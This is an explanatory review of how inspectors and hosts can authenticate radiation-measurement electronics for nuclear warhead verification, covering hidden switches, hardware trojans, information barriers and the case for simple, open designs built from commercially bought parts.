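# Designing inspection electronics for authentication with simple, open and commercially bought components

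## Why inspection equipment needs two kinds of trust

Arms control inspectors sometimes have to measure objects that they are not allowed to see. A nuclear warhead is the standard case. Its owner keeps the design secret, so inspectors checking whether a sealed container holds a warhead must rely on a radiation detector, electronics that process the detector's signal, and a display. The owner has good reason to control those electronics, because secret data passes through them, but that control gives the inspectors good reason to suspect them. Since about 1990, laboratories and universities have looked for equipment that both sides could accept. One approach is to build the device to a public design, using a small number of ordinary components bought on the open market. Agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence would raise a similar problem, because inspectors would have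 to monitor data centres full of their owners' confidential information.

Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe how this kind of nuclear inspection would work. They worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that was preparing for inspections at Mayak, a Russian store for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. An item in a closed container sits beside gamma-ray and neutron detectors, and electronics behind a barrier check whether the contents match the owner's declaration. The visiting inspectors may not see the detector data or touch the machine. They see only a green light if the item passes or a red light if it fails. If someone opens the machine while a secret item is present, a watchdog circuit shuts it down and erases the data.

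In the early 2000s, a Russian weapons expert watched a demonstration of such a system at a US national laboratory and said, "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it" (Kütt and Glaser, 2017, *Vintage Verification*). Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who designs inspection devices, sided with the expert in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. He pointed out that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can build a machine that turns green whenever the state wants. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) describes a motive for such cheating: the state could dismantle "hoax objects" in front of the inspectors and keep its real warheads in a secret reserve.

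Showing inspectors the data would settle their doubts, but it would also expose secrets about the weapon. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) write that radiation measurements generally reveal design information and could help someone reverse engineer a warhead. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, list sensitive details such as the ratio of explosive yield to mass and the techniques for making warheads small. A leak could help another country develop a better weapon sooner, or let a rival model the warhead and tune its defences. Partly for this reason, treaties between Washington and Moscow concentrated on missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves.

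### Authentication and certification

The *host* is the party whose objects or facilities are inspected, and the *inspector* is the party that checks compliance. (Nuclear papers also call the inspector the "monitor" or "monitoring party"; papers on AI verification call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".) The *information barrier* is a system between them that processes secret measurements and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) point out in *Authentication Procedures* that although the barrier hides the data, the inspector may still know everything about how the machine turns that data into a result. The inspector's confidence therefore has to come largely from knowledge of the machine.

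*Authentication* is how the inspector gains confidence that the equipment reports true results and that nobody has altered it. *Certification* is how the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use near its weapons and leaks no secrets. Both words have other uses. In computer security, authentication usually means checking a user's identity. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used the word for the validity of data, and "vulnerability assessment" for checks on equipment.

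An information barrier thus moves the problem from the warhead to the electronics, as Kowitt and colleagues observe. It also makes the inspector's half of the problem harder. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) noted that a barrier that is very good at protecting the host's secrets is just as good at hiding from the inspector anything that could confirm the declaration.

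The inspector's greatest fear is a *hidden switch*, a concealed function that changes the result when a secret trigger arrives. The trigger might be a radio signal or a particular set of circumstances. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, explained that ordinary testing misses the switch because the equipment performs correctly during the test and gives altered results during actual use. If the inspector brings a radioactive source of known composition and the machine identifies it correctly, that shows only that the machine works when the trigger is absent. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, concluded that functional testing alone would expose the switch only if someone compelled the host to supply the trigger. Tests are still useful for finding poor design, faulty assembly and broken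 parts.

A hidden switch can sit in software or in hardware. A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change made to a chip or circuit during design, manufacture or delivery. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on detecting such changes, divides a trojan into a trigger, which responds only to rare conditions so that production tests miss it, and a payload, which then alters the circuit's behaviour. Some payloads change what a circuit computes and others leak information. The inspector has to worry about a payload that turns a fail into a pass, and the host about one that leaks the measurement.

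Three types of chip are common in inspection designs. A *microcontroller* is a small processor with its memory and input-output circuits on one chip. An *FPGA* (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic circuits a designer configures after manufacture. An *ASIC* (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip with one function, fixed at manufacture. All three can contain far more transistors than anyone can check. Kowitt and colleagues judge that current techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors with features of roughly 50 nanometres, which are much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

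The inspector and the host nonetheless want much the same machine. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both authentication and certification to checking that the equipment performs the agreed functions and has no others. MacArthur and colleagues reviewed fourteen design principles, including simplicity, openness and complete documentation, and judged only two irrelevant to the inspector and two irrelevant to the host. The two sides seriously disagree about who holds the machine and when.

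### Attributes and templates

An *attribute* system checks whether an item has certain properties that the parties agreed on beforehand. To keep the measured values secret, it reports only whether each one is above or below a threshold. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes a trial at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000, when a Russian delegation watched American scientists measure a real pit, the plutonium core of a weapon. The machine tested six attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass, its age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide. The mass threshold was 500 grams. The United States had already disclosed that each of its plutonium pits contains at least that much, so a pass revealed nothing new. This approach is complex because the parties must negotiate every property and threshold, and the software must contain enough physics to extract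 each quantity from the raw signal.

*Template matching* compares an item's measured signature with that of a trusted reference item, often called a "golden copy" or "golden warhead". The machine only has to check whether the two signatures agree, without interpreting their features. Kütt and Glaser point out that this permits simple, low-resolution detectors and measurements of a few minutes, where attribute systems can need several hours. Template matching therefore suits simple electronics better, but the parties must first find a reference that the inspector trusts, for example by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile while the inspector watches. Someone also has to store the recorded template between inspections, and it is another secret for the host to guard.

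### Who holds the machine last

Before a measurement, the host wants to examine the equipment thoroughly and then keep it away from the inspector, in case the inspector adds a transmitter or a hidden memory. That examination is also the host's best opportunity to tamper. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, illustrate the risk with New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. An inspecting party that supplied its own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and the equipment stayed in a host-controlled building between uses. These terms were workable because the treaty permitted only simple neutron counting, mainly to confirm that certain objects were *not* nuclear. A machine that measures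 warheads directly would be more complicated and have more secret information to protect.

The conflict becomes sharper after the measurement. The machine has processed secret data, and traces may remain in its memory, storage or firmware (the software stored in a device's chips). The host wants to keep the machine, perhaps for good. The inspector would like to take this unit to a laboratory and cut its chips open, because no other unit produced the green light. It follows from the host's position, as Tolk states, that nobody may take samples for laboratory examination from a system that has measured a sensitive item.

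Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the machine in private, and only one can be. Kouzes and Fuller expected that to be the host, which would supply the equipment and never give the inspector private access just before a secret measurement. Sandia National Laboratories likewise wrote, in a manual for one of its template systems that Kütt and Glaser quote, that the host country must provide the equipment because protecting classified information matters more.

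MacArthur and colleagues thought the imbalance was smaller than it looks. Most such treaties are reciprocal, so the host will later be the inspector and has a reason not to exploit its position, and either party can veto a design it dislikes. Reciprocity gives less protection in an agreement among many states, where, as Brotz notes, a party may inspect without ever hosting. MacArthur and colleagues also proposed that the host certify several identical machines, and that the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. This helps a good deal, but the inspector still never opens the machine that measured the warhead, and must trust that nobody altered or swapped it in the meantime.

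Nobody has fully resolved the conflict. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a system that a host would allow near classified items and that also gave an inspector high confidence in the result. Five years later Vavrek and colleagues still described authentication as an open problem in arms control.

### What an unauthenticated machine is worth

Geelhood and fellow engineers at PNNL argued in 2001 that if the inspector cannot establish that the measuring system is credible, it would be much more cost-effective simply to trust the host's declaration about the canister than to trust the host's declaration about the machine. The inspector came because the host's word about the canister was not enough. If the host built the machine and no one else has examined it, trusting its green light means taking the host's word about the machine instead. The inspector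 is then still relying on an unsupported statement, despite having paid for detectors and computers.

The argument applies in full only to a machine that the inspector has had no chance to check. Authentication comes in degrees, which Kouzes and Fuller graded on five levels, starting from unauthenticated. Kouzes and colleagues expected cost and time to grow faster than confidence, and expected that no amount of spending would bring certainty. Even a partial check has some value, because a host that wants to cheat must then alter a physical device and risk discovery, whereas a false declaration requires no tampering.

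The argument is probably strongest as advice about money. The same limited budget pays for design, construction and authentication, so a shortcut in construction can cost more than it saves. Geelhood and colleagues gave the example of software that comes without its source code. Buying it saves a little at first, but somebody then has to reverse engineer it at huge expense before the inspector can trust it.

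### Three design rules

It is therefore cheapest to deal with authentication before building the machine. PNNL wrote detailed guidelines for designers, and three rules summarize much of the later work.

The device should have few parts, to prevent a hidden switch from going unnoticed among parts too numerous or too small to check. Kouzes and Fuller warned that authentication becomes harder and more expensive with every added function and interaction between components. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that designers tend to add features here and there until no one really understands the device. To avoid this, Kütt and Glaser used a 1970s home-computer processor. Kowitt and colleagues used no processor, building their device from about 500 separate components that an inspector can X-ray or test one at a time.

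The design should be public so that neither side can insert what MacArthur and colleagues call a "black box", an element that the other party does not fully understand. Complete documents also let the inspector compare the finished device with its design and notice an extra wire or an unexplained chip. PNNL's guidelines asked for complete documentation that the parties could share. Publishing it also lets outsiders look for faults.

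The parts should be *commercial off-the-shelf* (COTS) products, which anyone can buy and which were not made for the inspection, and the buyer should stay anonymous. Tolk called such purchases "blind buys" and recommended them for hardware and software wherever possible. They are meant to stop an adversary from preparing a doctored part for this customer, because a seller who does not know which order is for the inspection does not know which chip to replace. Anonymity does not protect against a flaw that the manufacturer built into every copy, or against a substitution after the purchase. Kowitt and colleagues concede that even their simple circuit could receive a malicious component at the factory or in shipping.

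## Specify the permitted functions and remove the rest

There are too many possible triggers for an inspector to find a hidden switch by trial and error. For each trial, the inspector would have to place an item that ought to fail in front of the detector, feed in a candidate trigger and see whether the light turned green. A trigger of *n* binary digits (bits) has 2ⁿ possible values. At two minutes per measurement, an inspector working day and night would need about 4 years to try all 1,048,576 values of a 20-bit trigger, and about 4,000 years for a 30-bit trigger.

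| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time at two minutes per trial | Time at 1,000 trials per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 34 hours | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 4 years | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | about 4,000 years | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 4 million years | 35 years |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 70 trillion years | 585 million years |

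The last column covers the case where the inspector can bypass the detector and inject artificial signals directly into the electronics. The inspector would then find a 30-bit trigger in under two weeks. But the host chooses the trigger's length, and a 64-bit trigger takes only eight characters of ordinary text.

The real search would be harder, because the inspector does not know how the trigger arrives. The host could send it by radio while the inspector was pressing buttons. Researchers who look for trojans inside single chips face the same difficulty. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) lists rare values, delays and rare sequences of inputs as the usual activation conditions. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains that an attacker can also combine several rare signals and spread them over several steps, which makes the number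 of cases to test grow exponentially. In one example from *DETERRENT* (2022), a paper on finding triggers with machine learning, a defender needs up to 20 million test patterns to be sure of activating the trojan. Chip-testing equipment can run millions of patterns quickly, but 20 million tests at two minutes each would take 76 years.

No host would allow years of testing. MacArthur and colleagues expected severe limits on tests at a warhead site, and found it hard to imagine how an inspector could put a reference source into the machine without the host knowing which source it was.

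Someone who reads a circuit diagram can notice a path from an unused connector to the green lamp without having to search for the signal that would activate it. Software can help by flagging gates that are fed by an unusual number of signals and whose output can reach the outside. This works best when the design is small enough to read and has few places to hide anything. The designer therefore lists the permitted functions, then removes every other part that could let in a trigger or contain an unlisted function. The 2001 PNNL guidelines apply this to the Mayak equipment part by part.

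### Ways in for a trigger

Geelhood and colleagues expected the Mayak machine to contain some kind of PC, and preferred a single-board computer to a laptop because an inspector can see all of it without risking damage. Such boards come with connectors that an inspection does not need, such as those for floppy disks and hard disks, and each one is a path to the processor. The team wanted every unused line wired permanently to ground so that no other component could take control of it. They also considered using the spare disk lines to drive the pass and fail lights, which would eliminate the need for a circuit board. They admitted that this unusual arrangement might be harder to check than the board it replaced, and called the choice subjective.

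A video card is hard to justify under the same rule. The machine that measured a pit at Los Alamos in 2000 had video cards to drive temporary displays, although the serial ports already on its computer boards could have served the same purpose.

Buttons are harder to deal with because somebody has to start the measurement. Geelhood and colleagues pointed out that the length of a press, or the gap between two presses, could serve as a trigger. To hide the length, they proposed a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Pressing the button sets the bit, and the computer reads it and clears it. The computer can detect that someone pressed the button, but not for how long. The flip-flop doesn't hide the gap between presses, so the parties have to control that through the inspection procedure. They also have to consider information that the host supplies legitimately, such as the value of a bar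 code or the weight of a canister.

Blocking radio signals requires a metal enclosure and a test of how well it works. The detector also needs testing, because the helium-filled tubes that count neutrons have a history of reacting to radio and radar. A transmitter near the machine might therefore add false counts even if no one has altered a chip. The guidelines propose aiming a radar gun or similar source at the sensors to see whether the readings change.

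The machine should also receive no input that reveals a test is in progress, because a hidden function could use it to stay dormant during tests. If the machine has no such input, the host must trigger the function some other way. Geelhood and colleagues would permit an "open" mode, in which the machine measures unclassified sources and displays more detail, only if the machine cannot sense which mode it is in. For a similar reason, the analysis software should have no access to the security switches that detect an open door.

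### Places for a function to sit

Spare memory can hold software that nobody has examined, or old data that the host wants to substitute for new. The best solution is a memory chip just large enough for the job. Failing that, the designer can disable the address lines that lead to the unused part. Geelhood and colleagues wanted any remaining unused bytes to hold a value that can't be changed without first erasing the whole block. In common types of flash memory, for example, erasing sets every bit to one and writing can only change ones to zeros, so a region full of zeros can't hold new data until the block is erased. If the instrument that sorts detector pulses by energy can store several spectra, it should clear all of them before each measurement. Otherwise, an old spectrum from a genuine warhead could be substituted for the new one.

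An operating system has much more room for hidden functions. The guidelines reject Windows because it is too complex to strip down, has undocumented features and comes without source code, and because corruption would be practically undetectable. The preferred alternative is an application that starts by itself and needs no operating system. White (2001), in *Increasing Inspectability of Hardware and Software for Arms Control and Nonproliferation Regimes*, suggested a compromise from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He recommended eCos, an open-source operating system with more than 200 configuration options, which a developer can cut down to four kilobytes. He contrasted it with an MS-DOS-compatible product whose source code would have cost each party about $10,000 and required five closed-source tools to rebuild the system.

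The program that remains should be hard to change. Someone can alter a file on a disk, or alter a program while the computer copies it into working memory. Geelhood and colleagues therefore wanted the code in a memory chip that can be written only once, with the processor reading instructions directly from that chip. Some rewritable chips need an unusually high voltage on one line before they can be rewritten. For these chips, the designer should ensure that an inspector can see that the voltage cannot be applied. The program should contain no unused code and never modify itself. An inspector should be able to compile the source code with the same compiler, preferably an open-source one, and obtain exactly the program in the device.

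These rules also count against some security features, because inspectors have to check those features too. The Los Alamos machine used a separate computer to compare results with the agreed thresholds. A hardware stage after it held the results and was meant to limit the damage from altered software. Geelhood and colleagues judged that the threshold software, or the programming of an interface card, could easily defeat that stage. Running the threshold program on one of the existing analysis computers would have spared inspectors from examining an extra computer, its start-up software and its operating system.

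### Boards that an inspector can follow

The layout of a circuit determines how long an inspection takes. On a hand-wired board, an inspector has to trace each wire with a meter. Geelhood and colleagues considered this a poor use of a short joint inspection, and warned that the host might not grant the necessary access. They made printed circuit boards the standard, preferably with two layers of copper tracks, one on each face. Boards with more layers have tracks buried inside to save space, but a machine that stays in one room doesn't need to be small.

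The same aim rules out ball-grid arrays, which are chips with their contacts hidden underneath. Inspectors should be able to photograph both sides of every board and read the original manufacturer's name and part number on each chip. Designers should correct mistakes by making a new board, since an added wire looks much the same whether it is a repair or sabotage.

Later designers followed some of this advice. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) describes a radiation portal monitor with separate modules for power, detection and alarms. The modules have simple two-layer boards so that inspectors could examine them by eye and with X-rays.

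### Comparing each step with the one before

Before the parties can remove unnecessary functions, they have to agree on which ones are necessary. In 2019 Brotz, an engineer at Sandia, described a way to apply such a list throughout the design. The parties first agree on requirements. If these are specific and complete, any function they do not mention is forbidden. Everything produced at later stages of the design must then show all the agreed functions and no others.

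Suppose the parties want a small circuit board that counts detector pulses for two minutes after someone presses a button, then lights a green lamp if the count has reached an agreed number and a red lamp otherwise. An engineer draws a schematic, a diagram of the components and their connections, and the inspector compares it with these requirements. The inspector would have reason to reject a schematic with a second path from the button to the green lamp, even if a board built from it passed every ordinary test. Once accepted, the schematic becomes the reference for the netlist, a list of which pins connect to which. The netlist is the reference for the layout, which fixes the position of every copper track, and the layout is the reference for the finished board.

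Brotz calls it a *functional comparison* when the inspector has to work out whether two items that look different, such as a schematic and a layout, describe the same circuit. An *exact comparison* is possible when the inspector already trusts a copy of the same item. After accepting the layout file, for example, the inspector can compare every later copy with it bit by bit and reject any that differs. Similarly, the inspector checks a compiled program against its source code once, and from then on checks that the installed program is identical to the accepted one.

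An exact comparison depends on the inspector seeing what is actually in the machine. A common shortcut is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. Tolk (2007), in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*, warned that a compromised computer can display the hash that the inspector expects. He recommended using a keyed hash, whose value depends on both the software and a key, and comparing it with the result from a trusted machine. If the key is new each time, the computer cannot store the correct value in advance. A compromised computer could still pass if it had room to keep a clean copy of the agreed software and calculate the hash from that, which is another reason to leave no spare memory.

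Functional comparisons leave more room for doubt, and Brotz proposed two measures of how well a method works. Counting a match as the positive result, he defines *sensitivity* as the share of faithful designs that the method accepts and *specificity* as the share of altered designs that it rejects. To measure sensitivity for the layout step, a tester would produce a faithful layout from each of several netlists and count how many the method accepts. To measure specificity, the tester would add or remove pieces of circuit in a netlist, lay out the altered versions and count how many the method rejects as not matching the original.

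A method that accepted 48 of 50 faithful layouts and rejected 45 of 50 altered ones would have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90%. The specificity would matter most to the inspector, because five altered layouts got through. Poor sensitivity would also cause trouble. If an honest design had to pass four independent comparisons with a sensitivity of 96% each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. After an alarm, the parties would have to decide whether they had found a fault in the method or a violation of the treaty.

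A good score in such a trial is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score depends on which alterations the testers thought of, and a host would look for one that the method misses. Brotz suggested that one organisation run blind tests on another's designs, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. More basically, many tools for functional comparison are still research projects or do not exist. The inspector could skip the intermediate steps and compare a finished device directly with the requirements, but Brotz expected that to be harder and less certain.

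The checks must also continue after the design is finished. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) says inspectors should establish that the built system is equivalent to the design they verified and that nobody alters its functions during operation.

### Counting what there is to check

A specification can easily limit the number of parts, but a designer can just as easily meet that limit without making the electronics easier to authenticate. White recommended LEON, an open-source processor designed for the European Space Agency. One attraction was its built-in memory controller, timers and serial ports, which other processors leave to separate chips. A simple computer might need only the LEON chip, two memory chips, a couple of chips to drive the serial lines and some basic logic. But the processor alone contains about 35,000 logic gates, while a hundred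 basic logic chips with four gates each contain only 400. The hundred chips would fill a much larger board but give an inspector far less to understand.

The number of parts is therefore only a proxy for how much someone has to check. Kowitt and colleagues' device has about 500 components, but they can be tested separately, so it leaves less to check than that number suggests. The public LEON design also gave White a reason to accept the extra gates, since an inspector can study the intended circuit. However, a public design does not establish that the chip being inspected contains that circuit.

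Interactions between components also add to the work of authentication, so the number of gates is not a complete measure either. Ten components that can all influence one another form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Polack and colleagues reduce these interactions by giving each module one simple function and letting data flow in only one direction. Signals pass from the detector through an amplifying and shaping stage to a histogram builder, which counts how many pulses fall into each energy range, and then to a processor and an output display. These five modules could form ten pairs, but the design allows only four links. The one-way links narrow the problem by preventing the processor from changing how the detector's signals are handled, but the processor can still give a false verdict on the data it receives.

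They would also limit the number of energy ranges. No designer can remove the detector input, and the host controls the item in front of the detector. A host might therefore hide the trigger in the radiation itself, perhaps by adding a small source that produces an odd pattern. In a simplified case where the host can make the count in each range either high or low, a histogram with 1,024 ranges could carry a 1,024-bit trigger. One with 16 ranges could carry only 16 bits, and an inspector could try every pattern in 91 days. Real counts can take more than two values, so the host would have more room than this. Sixteen ranges is still realistic, because one of Sandia's template systems already bases its analysis on 16 channels, which it condenses from 1,024.

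A specification could therefore set numerical limits on the bits that can enter during a measurement, writable memory, gates, program size and links between modules. It is uncertain how much easier each limit would make authentication. Brotz and Hymel (2016), in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, described the link between complexity and difficulty as "conventional wisdom" and planned to assess the value and cost of individual methods. The idea is very plausible, but it doesn't establish how much difficulty, say, a thousand more gates would add compared with one more connector.

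### Paying for design or for inspection

Removing unneeded functions takes engineering time and can reduce performance. Kouzes and colleagues accepted that designers might have to choose an older processor because newer ones have too many extra features. Geelhood and colleagues thought such sacrifices worthwhile. Software for Windows would have been easier to write, they argued, but checking the operating system would have added time and expense at Mayak. They made the same argument about general-purpose libraries for input and output. These save a programmer time, but the few lines the device needs are scattered through huge, interconnected files, and an inspector has to trace them all. Writing a short program for the task takes less work overall.

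Whether this holds for a particular device depends on how often it will be authenticated. If simplification adds *D* to the cost of the design and saves *S* at each authentication, it recovers the added cost after *D*/*S* authentications. A machine built for a single demonstration may never reach that number, but one in regular use could reach it quickly because inspectors may have to authenticate it again before each use and after every repair or upgrade.

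The calculation also depends on the device being used at all. Polack and colleagues point out that laboratories are designing this equipment for treaties that nobody has negotiated yet. A machine limited to one measurement is useless if the treaty requires another. They propose building a stock of simple modules that engineers can recombine. Sandia had some success with this around 2000, when two systems that measured different properties shared one processor design and its authentication procedures. However, a reusable module is less simple than one built for a single job because it needs more general connections and settings.

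Removing functions can also take away tools that inspectors need. They can't use a keyed hash without a way to enter a key and read the answer, or examine raw data from a test source without a connection for a recorder. The Los Alamos demonstration had already shown how difficult it is to debug software behind an information barrier. Geelhood and colleagues proposed attaching displays and recorders for unclassified tests and disconnecting them before a secret measurement. The connectors would remain, so the parties would have to list them among the permitted functions and agree how to block them when the warhead arrives.

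## Choose between a microcontroller, a PC, an FPGA and a custom chip

Most of the functions that a specification leaves out arrive with the processor. A designer who chooses a PC also gets its start-up software, spare ports and operating system, and somebody then has to check or disable all of them. Kütt and Glaser compared the processing hardware of eight warhead-inspection prototypes:

| Prototype | Method | Processing hardware | Clock speed | Operating system |
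|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Attributes (accounts differ) | Intel 186 and an FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom software |
| AMS/IB | Attributes | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS 6.22; also Windows on the 486DX |
| NG-AMS | Attributes | x86 PC for the measurement; 8051 microcontroller for the barrier | PC not given; 12 MHz | Windows XP Embedded; custom software |
| TRIS | Template | 586-class processor | Not given | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
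| NG-TRIS | Template | AMD 586 and an FPGA | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
| UKNI | Attributes | ATmega2560 microcontroller | 16 MHz | Custom software |
| IBX | Template | Xilinx Zynq-7010 (ARM processor and FPGA on one chip) | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Template | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

Brookhaven National Laboratory started CIVET in the late 1980s. Kütt and Glaser class it as an attribute system, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which oversees the US weapons laboratories, describes it as a template system that could have tested attributes with different software. The Russian delegation saw an AMS/IB at Los Alamos in 2000, and NG-AMS was the next generation. Sandia built TRIS and NG-TRIS. UKNI stands for the UK-Norway Initiative, the first such project to include a state without nuclear weapons. Kütt and Glaser's team at Princeton built IBX in 2015 and later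 built IBX II around the 1970s processor mentioned earlier.

Later hardware was not always simpler. CIVET had no general-purpose operating system, but more than a decade later NG-AMS ran Windows XP Embedded and other commercial software. The barrier in NG-AMS was only an 8-bit microcontroller, but a simple barrier can do little about a false result from the PC behind it.

### Why designers who wanted simplicity used PCs

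Most of these projects discussed simplicity as a way to build confidence, but Kütt and Glaser found that most did not achieve simplicity. Part of the reason is that some measurements need complex hardware and software. To find the isotopic ratio of plutonium, an attribute system can compare two gamma rays, one from plutonium-240 at 642 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and one from plutonium-239 at 646 keV. The sodium-iodide detector on IBX has a resolution of 6% near that energy, so it spreads each line over about 40 keV and merges the two. A germanium detector can separate them, but it needs cooling and more stable electronics, and the software must then measure small, partly overlapping peaks.

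At Los Alamos, Karpius and Williams, in *Designing Minimum-Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, tried to find the least computing power that would do this job. They calculated the ratio *R* of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 as

R = (I₆₄₂ / I₆₄₆) × (T₂₄₀ / T₂₃₉) × (B₆₄₆ / B₆₄₂)

where *I* is the area of a peak, *T* is the half-life of the isotope, and *B* is the share of its decays that produce that gamma ray. The formula assumes that the detector is equally efficient at the two energies, which are very close. Established programs fit curves to the spectrum, but this one simply adds up the counts in fixed regions and subtracts a straight-line background. It first corrects the energy scale with a peak from americium-241, and it removes the contributions of overlapping lines before calculating the ratio. On four test spectra, the results were comparable with those of FRAM, an advanced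 program for the same analysis.

Even this short program needed floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions. Karpius and Williams could not turn the values of *B* into whole numbers without losing accuracy. They had the same trouble with the neutron measurement, which gives the mass. Some plutonium isotopes fission spontaneously and release several neutrons at nearly the same moment, so the machine counts single neutrons, pairs and triples. Three equations relate these counts to three unknowns, including the "effective" mass of plutonium-240:

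²⁴⁰Pu(effective) = 2.52 × ²³⁸Pu + ²⁴⁰Pu + 1.68 × ²⁴²Pu

The two scientists tried to work backwards from acceptable masses to acceptable counts, so that the machine would only have to compare numbers. The equations are nonlinear, so the result was as complicated as they were.

Karpius and Williams chose a 32-bit processor with floating-point circuits, while the UK-Norway team used an 8-bit microcontroller in a device designed to find a plutonium isotope ratio. An 8-bit chip can handle larger numbers one byte at a time, but this takes extra software. Karpius and Williams chose the 32-bit processor partly because they preferred checking extra circuitry to checking extra software, since an established industry reverse engineers chips at reasonable cost and hardly anyone decompiles software by hand.

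Measuring several attributes adds equipment. AMS/IB used four computers to collect data from its detectors and a fifth to combine the results and interact with the user.

The NG-AMS team also used commercial hardware wherever it could to save development time, but according to Karpius and Williams the unused components became "a real problem" for authentication. They complained that most earlier projects had treated authentication as an afterthought. *Third Generation Attribute Measuring System 3G AMS*, the plan for a successor that nobody built, made authentication a key task because earlier work had never truly exercised it. Giving authentication a lower priority is understandable in a demonstration, where the machine has to work on the day and no inspector will reject it for having too much software.

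Commercial computers still appeal to some researchers. In *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) object that information barriers typically require custom hardware and limit how and where the parties can process data. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia proposed running the barrier on commercial systems to shorten development.

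Karpius and Williams thought commercial goals and authentication were almost completely opposed. A manufacturer adds features to sell one product to many kinds of customer, and the inspector has to examine every feature. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that British and American experts at a 2007 workshop found the choice between commercial and custom technology, which had polarised earlier work, much more complicated than they had thought. The objection to commercial products is strongest for finished instruments, which come with closed firmware and unneeded functions, and much weaker for a resistor or a basic logic chip bought on the open market.

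### Commercial pulse analysers

A processor is easy to overlook inside a multichannel analyser, the instrument that sorts detector pulses by energy. The analyser builds and stores the spectrum, so an altered analyser could change a few channels or substitute a whole spectrum, and every later stage would then process false data even if it worked correctly.

Geelhood and colleagues therefore recommended an analyser made entirely of hardware, without its own processor or software. Alternatively, the analysis computer could build the spectrum. Each pulse would interrupt the computer, which would read the pulse height and add one to the matching channel. They preferred either arrangement to a commercial analyser with an undisclosed program. They cited the Canberra Inspector, which apparently used an undocumented microprocessor to set parameters such as the detector's high voltage. An inspector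 could check some of those settings with a voltmeter, or by confirming that known peaks appeared in the right places, but neither check would show what else the microprocessor could do.

A small analyser can still be complex. The MCA-166, which the International Atomic Energy Agency used for many years, weighs only a kilogram, but it contains a microcontroller and depends on sophisticated software in an external PC. Karpius and Williams preferred to start from the M3CA, a portable analyser that Los Alamos developed in the early 1990s, and remove what they did not need. The M3CA had adjustable gain and a choice of 512 or 4,096 channels. Their version would have fixed settings and 512 channels, and cover only the part of the spectrum around the two plutonium lines.

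This trimming has a limit. A basic pulse-shaping circuit can leave a tail on each pulse, which distorts the peaks, and correcting this takes another circuit. An analyser that is too crude either blurs the lines that the germanium detector was supposed to separate or needs more complicated software to compensate.

### PCs

A PC can run any of the analyses described so far, but to authenticate the PC, an inspector has to examine the start-up software, the operating system, the application and every expansion card. Karpius and Williams explained the difficulty by counting *states*, the conditions a machine can be in. A simple circuit may have a handful of states, each leading to one or two others. A PC has a separate state for every combination of values in its processor and memory, and a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents. Keeping the application short doesn't solve this,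 because another program on the same computer can rewrite it in memory.

Many companies could have altered a PC, including the makers of its boards, firmware and operating system. The host could also alter it after delivery. Brotz argues that when deciding whether to trust commercial equipment, an inspector should treat it as belonging to the last party that had sole control of it. A sealed PC that the host buys from a shop and keeps until the inspection would therefore count as the host's own machine.

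The inspector also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how an altered compiler could add a secret password to the Unix login program while translating it. When the altered compiler translated a new compiler, it inserted the same trick there. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong. Karpius and Williams concluded that the inspection program should be short and written in assembly language, which corresponds closely to machine instructions, so that a person could check the result by hand. This is feasible for a few pages of code but not for a system as large as Windows.

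Designers have disagreed about whether to use one computer or several. Landry, Gratton and MacArthur (2002) compared the two options in 14 categories in *Multiple Processors vs. A Single Processor In Attribute Measurement Systems*. Using several processors with one task each was better in seven categories, including authentication and certification, a single processor was better in four, and the other three were ties. Geelhood and colleagues had recommended a single computer if it could do everything.

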